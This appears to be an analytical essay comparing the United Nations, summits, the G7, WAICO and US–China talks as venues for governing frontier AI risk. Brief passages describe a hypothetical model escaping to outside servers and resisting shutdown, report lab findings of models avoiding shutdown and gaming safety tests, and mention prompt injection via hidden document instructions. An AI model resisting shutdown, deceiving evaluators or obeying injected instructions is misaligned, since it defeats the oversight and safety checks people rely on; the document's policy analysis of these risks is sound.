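# The United Nations, summits and clubs as venues for governing frontier AI risk

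## Frontier AI risk and the bodies that might govern it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose because each can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023, governments have discussed the dangers of frontier AI at the United Nations, at a series of international summits, in the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies and in direct talks between the United States and China, whose officials first met on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024.

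Governments disagree about where to govern frontier AI risk. China favours the United Nations and has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Western states have put more of their effort into summits, the G7 and a network of government-backed safety institutes that test advanced models and study their risks. Arab News reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. That same week, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a standing dialogue.

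The dispute matters most for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass harm, chiefly from misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks and from loss of human control over AI systems. For example, a small group that has a laboratory and a dangerous pathogen but lacks expertise could misuse a model by getting the advice it needs at the steps where such attempts usually fail. Loss of control could happen without anyone intending harm. A model working unsupervised on a long software task might break into outside servers to help finish the task, then keep running there after its developer has tried to switch it off.

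Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, made the same distinction between the two sources of danger in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). He said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", which is a weaker claim than predicting such harm.

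Much of the international discussion of AI is about other subjects, such as economic development, human rights or weapons, so a body can do a lot of work on AI while hardly addressing catastrophic risk.

### Why one state's rules may not suffice

Models cross borders easily. A developer in one country can sell access over the internet to customers in most others. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Once people abroad have downloaded copies, no government can recall them. A state that bans its own developers from publishing dangerous models is still exposed to those published abroad.

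Attacks can cross borders too. A group planning to release a pathogen might use a model from one country, work in another and infect people in a third. Only the first country can readily impose rules on the developer, only the second can raid the laboratory, and the third may not learn of the attack until patients reach its hospitals.

Incidents pose a different problem because governments must respond quickly. If a runaway model is operating on servers in several countries, the governments there need a prompt warning from the government that oversees the developer. Without one, they may mistake an accident for a hostile act. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave similar reasons for the new talks with China, saying that the two governments want to prevent misunderstandings and that a direct channel should let either promptly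 warn the other of a serious incident.

Rivalry makes it even harder for one state to show restraint. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep its lead. A government that thinks this way will hesitate to slow its own companies unless it can see that its rival is slowing too. One could conclude either that the rivals should agree on common limits or that each should press ahead.

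Bengio told the Security Council in September 2026 that the threat was one that none of its members "can contain alone". Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with him, has named the United Nations as the body that could deal with it. Her conclusion does not follow from his premise, because even if no state can contain the threat alone, the number that need to act could be two, seven or 193. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, said that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries". If so, US and Chinese rules would reach most of them. National law is needed in any case, because an international limit on models has no effect until a national authority applies it to a company.

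### Six tasks

A venue, in the sense used here, is any body, meeting series or standing channel in which states discuss, agree or carry out measures. "Governing AI" is too vague a job to compare venues by. It breaks down into six tasks:

1. Assess evidence. Experts gather and judge what researchers know about the capabilities and dangers of models, so that governments can argue from the same facts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, exists for this.
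2. Agree limits. States settle what developers must not do, or may do only on conditions. An example would be a rule against releasing a model that gives real help with a pathogen until its safeguards have withstood outside attack.
3. Test models. Evaluators examine a model for dangerous capabilities, preferably before release. They need skill, computing power and the developer's permission or a law that compels it.
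4. Report incidents. A government tells others that a model has done serious damage or has escaped its developer's control, soon enough for them to act.
5. Verify compliance. Outsiders check that a state or company is keeping a commitment. Testing shows what a known model can do. Verification may also have to show that no undeclared model exists.
6. Enforce, or withhold supply. States impose a cost on those who break a limit, or deny them what they need to build dangerous systems, such as advanced chips.

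The tasks have very different requirements. A large body whose members often disagree can still assess evidence, since scientists can work largely from published research and no one is bound by the findings. Testing involves trade secrets and sometimes state secrets. Verification makes sense only once there is a limit to verify, and enforcement requires members that can punish violators or withhold what they need. Incident reporting requires less, since two governments can warn each other even if they agree on no limits.

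The verbs a government uses to describe a new venue also matter. Bessent said that Washington expects to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with Beijing, according to Sputnik. Exchanging practices could improve each country's tests, but it would not by itself let either government examine the other's models.

### Kinds of body and how they decide

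A universal body is open to every state, like the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members. A club is a group whose members decide who may join, such as the G7. Diplomats also call such groups minilateral. A supplier regime is a club of states that make a dangerous technology and coordinate their export controls on it, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear materials and equipment. A bilateral channel connects two governments through regular meetings, an emergency line or both.

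Some venues fit more than one of these types. A summit's host chooses who is invited, so the summits are also clubs with a changing membership. WAICO's founding agreement opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, though its Council approves applications (Magliveras 2026). Those rules are close to a universal body's, but the actual membership is narrower. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (SESEC 2026) listed 37 states, 29 of them in Asia and Africa, and did not include the United States or any other G7 state.

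Venues also differ in how they make decisions. Under majority rule, a text can pass despite a minority's objections. Most General Assembly resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, but the UN Charter requires two-thirds on important questions, including peace and security. Under consensus, a text passes only if no member formally objects, so any determined member can block it. A veto gives that blocking power to only some members. In the Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (the P5): China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

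A body can combine consensus with voting. WAICO's Council, for example, seeks consensus first, but if every effort to reach it fails, the Council can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that relies partly on conversations with language models, takes the main trade-off in choosing a voting rule from the legal scholars Posner and Sykes. As the required majority rises, decisions become harder to reach because more states must agree, but each state runs less risk of having a decision forced on it. States therefore accept unanimity more easily than majority voting. The note also cites a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, in which smaller and security-related bodies were more likely to require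 unanimity.

States that see frontier AI as a matter of national security will probably want the same protection. The United States and China have the most to lose from being outvoted, since most of the developers are based there. A majority in the General Assembly could pass a strict text that neither country applied. Forethought cites as a precedent the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and which the United States never joined. The note attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more. That was only part of the reason, since Washington objected both to its lack of control over decisions and to the original treaty's rules on sharing mining technology. Still, a body for frontier AI could also lose an indispensable member over control of decisions.

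### What binds whom

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. A government usually consents by signing the treaty and later ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. Signing alone does not bind the state to the treaty's main duties, and the treaty enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified it.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the early signatories to what the Council billed as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI*. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which lists no ratification by Canada or Japan,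 both of which signed in February 2025. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so even full ratification would not produce a regime for catastrophic risk.

WAICO is also based on a treaty, which needs only three ratifications to enter into force. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November that China had become the first of 38 founding members to approve it. The organisation has a civilian remit, and joining it does not commit a state to any particular limit on its AI models.

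The Security Council can impose duties on states that had no say in them, as it did with its sanctions on North Korea, because every UN member agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. No other venue has that power. However, any of the five permanent members can veto a binding decision, and many of the Council's statements and resolutions are not binding.

A political declaration records what governments say they intend to do, but it is not legally binding. Declarations are quick to make and can include governments that would never sign a treaty. The US–China AI dialogue rests on an even looser basis, a pair of announcements. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but both describe talks about risks and benefits, and a channel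 for incidents.

General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, so they have much the same legal force as a declaration. Magliveras argues that the current UN initiatives on AI cannot lead to binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. This seems a fair description of the present mandates, but it does not show that the United Nations is incapable of producing a treaty. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and states then ratified it.

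The table compares the venues. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no role in AI and appears only as an example of a supplier regime.

| Venue | Members | Decision rule | Legal force | Do the US and China both take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority; two-thirds on important questions | Recommendations | Yes |
| The Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Discussion, without votes on rules | None | Open to both |
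| The Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Experts agree their reports | None | States have no seats |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto | Can bind all UN members | Yes, each with a veto |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Consensus, failing that two-thirds | Treaty sets up the body; no limits on models | China only |
| AI summits | States that the host invites | Each state chooses whether to sign | Political declarations | Varies; both signed at Bletchley in 2023 |
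| G7 | Seven states, with the EU attending | Consensus | Political commitments | US only |
| Network of safety institutes | Nine states and the EU at its founding | Agreement among the institutes | None | US only |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, and the EU | Each state decides for itself | Treaty, binding on its parties | US signed in 2024; China has not |
| US–China AI dialogue | Two governments | Both must agree | Political announcements | Yes |
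| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 states | Consensus | Guidelines that members apply through national law | Yes |

China emphasizes the United Nations and Western governments emphasize clubs, but each also works outside its preferred venue. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, some months before China brought one of its own. Estonia shares the chair of the UN's Global Dialogue with El Salvador, and the French foreign minister presided when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council in September 2026. China, for its part, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first safety summit, which the British government convened.

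WAICO is not a UN body either, although the UN Secretary-General attended its signing ceremony. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, a phrase that would fit many organisations outside the UN system. China's 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Beijing to use both, first building agreement among WAICO's members and then coordinating their positions at the UN in New York and Geneva.

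## The case for the United Nations

Supporters of the United Nations start from who would suffer if frontier AI went wrong, which is a far larger group of countries than those that build it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Every state bears the risks of AI, whether or not it has developers of its own.
2. States that must live under rules should help to make them.
3. Only the United Nations includes every state.
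4. Therefore the United Nations should be the main venue for governing AI.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the Chinese government and many developing countries all argue along these lines. The UN says on its Global Dialogue page that no country can address the opportunities or risks of AI alone. Guterres has put more weight on membership. When the Dialogue opened in Geneva, he said it gave every country "a seat at the table" for the first time, IT-Online reported. The idea that those affected should shape the rules has supporters in rich countries too. Majed Al Mesmar, an Emirati regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's AI envoy, endorsed it in their *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* after an earlier UN meeting. They added that countries would need capacity building to make use of their seats. This means help to gain the skills, computing power and institutions needed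 to use and govern AI.

Supporters most often cite figures from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group that Guterres appointed. The group found that seven countries belonged to every initiative in a sample of international AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries belonged to none. The sample included a G7 ministerial statement, so no country outside the G7 could have belonged to all of them. The figure of 118 is better evidence, because some of the other initiatives could have admitted those countries.

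Supporters also differ over how large a role the UN should have. The UN secretariat presents the Dialogue as a "universal home" that complements existing efforts, which would allow the summits and clubs to continue. Beijing goes further, claiming that the UN should be the "main channel".

### China's texts

President Xi Jinping announced China's first full statement of its position on AI governance in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley safety summit, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and objected to "unilateral coercive measures"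 that disrupt the supply chain. Chinese officials use that phrase for sanctions and export controls, such as the American limits on advanced chips.

The Initiative also covers safety, proposing that countries test AI systems according to their level of risk, keep AI under human control and work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. Its final paragraph supports discussions "within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". A few days later, China's UN ambassador sent the text to Guterres. The UN's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists the Biological Weapons Convention and information security among its agenda items, alongside sustainable development, so China presented its proposal partly as a security matter.

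The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), also from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, followed in July. It has 13 points, and the eleventh contains the familiar phrase about taking the UN "as the main channel". That point is about carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology, with the stated goal of helping developing countries bridge the digital divide. A separate point on safety calls for timely risk assessment, a testing system, shared information about threats and an emergency response, but it does not mention the UN or any other venue. Beijing's best-known commitment to the UN therefore applies most clearly to development, and it is less clear that China wants the UN to handle frontier risk.

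The 2025 plan also lacks the 2023 language about an international institution to govern AI. China instead backed the UN's Panel and Dialogue, neither of which can make rules. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO the same day, arguing that global AI governance was fragmented and needed a framework based on broad consensus, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

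### Two General Assembly resolutions

Between the two documents, in July 2024, China brought resolution 78/311 on capacity building to the General Assembly. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), encouraged developed countries to offer training, technical assistance and joint research laboratories, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner free to refuse. It also encouraged more financing for developing countries, without naming an amount. Developing countries were to use this help and build AI into their national plans. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles these countries face "within existing resources", so the UN got no new money for the work.

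More than 140 countries sponsored the text, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, with American support. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) described over 140 countries "saying yes", but that figure is the number of sponsors. Adoption without a vote means only that no government cared enough to ask for one, which is easier to achieve for a non-binding text.

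Resolution 78/311 has very little on catastrophic risk. In the preamble, member states recognised that improper or malicious design and use of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". They also noted that open-source software and open models carry potential risks as well as benefits. The resolution does not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of human control, and contains no request to test models before release or to report incidents. It also excludes military AI.

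China was not among the first sponsors of the American-led resolution 78/265 of March 2024, but it joined later, and the total reached 123, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The American-led resolution offers more on safety. The draft that the UN General Assembly adopted, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), encourages measures to identify, test and reduce risks "prior to the deployment and use" of AI systems. It also supports ways for users and third parties to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents, and investment in safeguards, including physical security.

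The difference is easy to overstate, since the American resolution also excludes military uses and is formally about sustainable development. Its long list of measures to help poorer countries includes the same transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms. Its warning about accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors" comes at the end of a paragraph on discrimination, privacy and slower development. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* records that the American delegate spoke of "existential challenges" when she introduced the text, but her example was the effect of AI-generated content on elections.

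China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and described the American one as "more general". He told reporters that China had also wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance. China got less than that in resolution 78/311, in which the Assembly supported a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation", a role the UN has had for decades. The 140 sponsors did not endorse the UN as the main venue for governing AI, let alone frontier models.

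### What China stands to gain

Outside observers usually explain China's preference by its interests, most obviously its interest in winning the support of developing countries. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Beijing's strategy as wooing the Global South and using its weight to help set international norms. The General Assembly suits that strategy because every state has one vote there and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, has more than 130 members. China can offer these countries some 5,000 planned training places, according to Chatham House, and Chinese companies' capable open-weight models, which are much cheaper to run than the leading American ones.

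China also wants to weaken the case for export controls. On the day the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, Fu attacked an American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI and chips, contrasting it with the resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The resolution cannot lift export controls, but it allows Beijing to say that Washington is acting against a principle the United States accepted.

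Standing is harder to measure. ABC News took the two resolutions as a sign that the United States and China were both determined to be key players in shaping AI. China is outside the G7 and was only a guest at Bletchley, but its permanent seat on the Security Council formally gives it the same rank as the United States.

Chinese scholars give a different account. Liang Zheng, a scholar of AI governance, wrote in a column for the state news agency, *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (2025), that the 2025 plan reflected "broad international consensus" and that the task was now to carry it out. The column presents China as giving form to what many countries already agree on. Fei Yanying and Zhao Kai of Dalian University of Technology likewise discussed the 2023 Initiative's significance for the world, in one of five Chinese essays that Backer (2024) published in translation. Fu's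 own explanation was that the AI gap between North and South was widening.

The claim of consensus is weak for the Action Plan, which came out of a Shanghai conference whose opening drew representatives of only about 40 countries and international organisations. The claim is stronger for capacity building, which had 140 sponsors.

The two accounts are compatible, since a government can believe in a principle that also serves its interests. Cases where the principle conflicts with Beijing's interests would be more informative, and one may be coming. The 2023 Initiative called for making AI available to the public "under open-source terms", but Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. If Beijing stops the downloads, it will be withholding technology on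 security grounds, much as it accuses Washington of doing.

China's motives do not determine whether the argument is sound, and Guterres and El Salvador make much the same argument without sharing those motives.

### Who has a claim to make the rules?

The easiest premise to accept is that every state bears the risk. A pandemic started with the help of an AI model would reach countries with no AI developers, and it would probably kill more people where hospitals are weakest. The UN goes further in a press release, EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which describes the countries most exposed to AI's consequences as those with the least say. That is plausible for a pandemic, but rich countries may be more exposed to a large cyber attack because their economies depend more on computer networks.

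In their premise about making rules, supporters treat as one two principles that political theorists keep apart: that everyone a decision *affects* should have a say in it, and that the say belongs to those it *binds*. The two usually give similar answers within a single country, where most people affected by a law must also obey it, but they give different answers for frontier AI. A rule that developers must test a model before release would affect everybody but bind only a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China. Under the second principle, those two governments could make the rule on their own. El Salvador has a claim to take part only under the first.

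Other measures would bind far more states. An agreement to stop anyone from running a dangerous open-weight model would put duties on every country with a suitable data centre, and every government could be required to report incidents. The UN's supporters can rely on either principle for these measures, and their case is much stronger.

Even where the argument holds, it supports a right to take part in making rules, and consultation might satisfy that right without making the UN the main venue. Supporters could answer that clubs tend to consult outsiders only after settling the important points. That complaint seems fair, since 118 countries were in none of the initiatives the Advisory Body sampled.

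### What a seat is worth

The UN's membership is universal, but its members do not always take part. Delegations from 163 countries, about 30 fewer than the UN has members, attended the first Dialogue, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More seriously, Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, described the United States as staying outside the Dialogue or on its edges. Being open to the United States does little for the UN's case if the United States chooses not to take part.

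Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, sympathise with the Dialogue's aims. They welcomed the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as chairs and the high share of written submissions from Asia and Africa, which was more than half. But they argue that putting ministers, company executives and campaigners in one room does not remove the differences in power between them. They also found it unclear how far the submissions would shape the outcome, and pointed out that the Dialogue has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Participants from the Global South also face practical obstacles, and CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* includes a request for help with their visas.

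A UN seat seems to give countries influence over the agenda. After the Geneva meeting, the two chairs listed four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The areas were AI's promise for development, where the chairs stressed building capacity as well as access; the divides between countries in computing power, data and skills; human rights, particularly the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. The list closely matches developing countries' priorities, and none of the four areas is about dangerous capabilities or model testing. This suggests that smaller states can decide much of what the UN discusses, although they have no comparable influence over what AI developers do.

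### Does development crowd out frontier risk?

Aneja and Gupta complain that the Dialogue's organisers placed opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. A critic concerned about catastrophic risk could go further and argue that two days a year is very little time for delegations from 163 countries, and that most of their governments face more pressing problems than a model escaping the control of a company in California.

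The UN's consultation, which received more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals between January and July 2026, offers some evidence of what participants want. According to the UN's press release, governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The release gives no tallies by group, so it is impossible to tell how wide the gap was. The OECD (2026) submission shows that respondents could choose up to four of the seven themes on the form, so a government that put capacity building first could also have chosen safety.

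Not everyone who ranked safety first was thinking of catastrophe. The theme was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems", which covers a great deal. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, put human rights and transparency under AI safety. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an alliance of companies and rights groups, argued in a joint submission that the UN's approach to safety should "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". Others did have catastrophe in mind. The civil society report from Geneva, for example, lists AI that enhances chemical, biological or nuclear threats among the things states should prohibit.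 Respondents to the consultation widely supported "safety" but agreed much less about what the UN should do under that heading.

Supporters of the UN reply that building capacity supports safety, because a state without capacity cannot carry out safety rules. If states agree to warn one another when an AI system is running out of control on servers in their territory, a government's promise is useless if it has no one able to recognise such a system or to order a data centre to shut it down. Similarly, if a group is trying to make a pathogen with a model's help, the country where it works needs investigators who know what to look for. A gap in any one country's capacity could affect all the others.

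The reply also has a political side, since few governments will accept duties from a body that offers them nothing. Several contributors to the consultation therefore proposed a bargain. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for money for capacity and agreed "red lines", or uses of AI that states would rule out. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for mandatory risk assessments and public finance. It also borrowed a principle from climate diplomacy, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states have duties but richer ones carry more of the burden. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue develop one framework for evaluating frontier AI and another for capacity. Such bargains have worked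 before. Most states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament.

The reply seems right about some kinds of capacity. Regulators, model evaluators and emergency teams help a country carry out safety rules. Faster internet connections, farm software and training in how to use AI at work may do more for its people, but they do little to contain a dangerous model. In resolution 78/311, the Assembly mostly encouraged help with developing and using AI. China's 2025 plan comes closer to building safety capacity when it proposes platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments.

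Some kinds of help with access to AI could add to the danger. A government that downloads a strong open-weight model no longer depends on a foreign supplier, which is a gain for a poor country. But anyone else there can download the same model and remove its safeguards, so the government then has a greater need for investigators and emergency teams.

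## How the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue work

The United Nations had no body for assessing AI as a whole until Guterres appointed an advisory group of 39 experts in October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and made seven recommendations, including an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the Panel directly to the group's work. The group also considered an international AI agency but chose not to recommend one at that stage.

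Three days after the report came out, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments committed to setting up the Panel and the Dialogue but left the details for later. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed, which took eleven months.

Negotiators widened the exclusion of military AI during drafting, which matters for catastrophic risk. The June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) said only that the resolution itself did not cover military AI. By 17 July, the draft also excluded the military domain from "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and resolution 79/325 kept that wording.

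The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means the United States did not ask for one. The United States did object to another text at the same meeting, casting the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

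| Date | Step | Months since the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres appoints the advisory body | – |
| 19 September 2024 | The advisory body publishes its final report | – |
| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact | 0 |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 | 11 |
| 25 September 2025 | Governments formally launch the Dialogue in New York | 12 |
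| 12 February 2026 | The Panel members' three-year term begins | 17 |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel publishes its preliminary report | 21 |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Dialogue meets in Geneva | 21 |

Governments waited 21 months after the Compact, and ten months after the resolution, for a first report. Negotiation and recruitment took up most of that time, since the panel's members needed less than five months to produce the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length grew at least eightfold during the 21 months.

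### Who sits on the Panel and who pays for it

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for choosing the scientific panel's members. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. He must give "due consideration" to government nominees, but members serve in a personal capacity and UN employees cannot join. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

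The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from 37 countries, and the United States, China and Germany have two each, the maximum. The United States and China, whose companies build almost all frontier models, therefore hold a tenth of the seats.

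Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No kind of interest automatically disqualifies a candidate, however. The Assembly required the UN to make donations public, but not these disclosures. As soon as the Assembly made the appointments, Ukraine's delegate expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, alleging close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

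The Panel has no budget of its own. The UN secretariat supports it "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations can add voluntary donations. The Panel lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, as donors for the first report. The UN's existing resources are scarce, and in a UN transcript of the launch briefing, Guterres discusses the cash problems caused by unpaid contributions before turning to AI.

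The Panel synthesises existing research in an annual report and, when it thinks them necessary, shorter thematic briefs. Its reports must be relevant to policy but "non‑prescriptive". At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicise its work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that this restraint made the report usable in Washington and Beijing.

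The Panel does not always keep to this rule. Its members assume that the UN is the world's leading forum for cross-border risks as large as those of AI. They describe the AI summits and the network of safety institutes as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and call a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. The Panel offers little evidence for these judgements about venues, and a government that distrusts the UN could reasonably cite them as a sign that the Panel is not neutral on where AI should be governed.

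### The American vote against

The United States objected before the Panel had written anything. In February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the members, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported.

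The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Neither body can regulate anything, so the explanation fits a future UN regulator better than the Panel. The worry could still be reasonable if Washington thinks an official assessment will later become the basis for rules. But the United States had let the resolution creating both bodies pass six months earlier. The US list of proper UN tasks also weakens the argument, since an AI-assisted pandemic or a large cyber attack would be a matter of peace and security.

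Other governments accepted the Panel but wanted different things from it. China's delegate asked it to treat capacity building as a "core issue", while the British delegate asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and differences of opinion.

### What the Panel found

The Panel reported a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. There is no scientific guarantee that such systems will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, so a model might pass a safety evaluation by behaving well only during the test. The Panel concluded that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as developers give systems more freedom to act.

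The evidence behind these statements is uneven. The Panel cites a 2024 survey of published examples for deception and a 2025 study of language models for test recognition. It gives no reference for the claim that the risk grows significantly. Its source for the lack of reliable control methods is a 2015 theoretical paper that predates today's language models. The laboratory cases show that models *can* behave this way, but not how often deployed systems would do so or how much damage would follow.

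The findings on cyber attacks are more concrete. An AI model that can find software flaws for repair can also find them for attackers. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to its Mythos model so that they could look for weaknesses in widely used software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine with two packets of data. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

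Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic and Mozilla themselves. The Panel warned that government experts mainly see the test results developers choose to share. The Panel is no better placed, since it has no access to the models. Mozilla's figures are easier to trust than a developer's description of its own model, because Mozilla had real bugs to fix.

Biological misuse, the other main kind, gets much less space. The Panel wrote that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered pathogens. But it listed the subject among the areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", because researchers poorly understand how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The members also took the ban on military subjects to exclude the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse, which would seem to prevent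 the Panel from assessing how AI might help a state's weapons programme.

The Panel said that developers of closed models have the greatest ability to prevent misuse and developers of open-weight models have almost none, but it called even the closed developers' ability "currently insufficient". Attackers got AI coding agents already in wide use to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents the agents read. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a safeguard that an American company tested at home may work less well in East Africa.

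The Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary company commitments, but limited evidence about whether they work.

### How sure the Panel is

The Panel warned in general terms that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave no probabilities for such outcomes and, unlike the UN's climate panel, did not grade its confidence in each finding.

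At the launch, Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty people from different backgrounds had to agree on it, she said, so the most contested claims needed the most evidence and negotiation. But according to the report's disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which findings divided the members, although the Panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. The British request for published procedures was therefore sensible.

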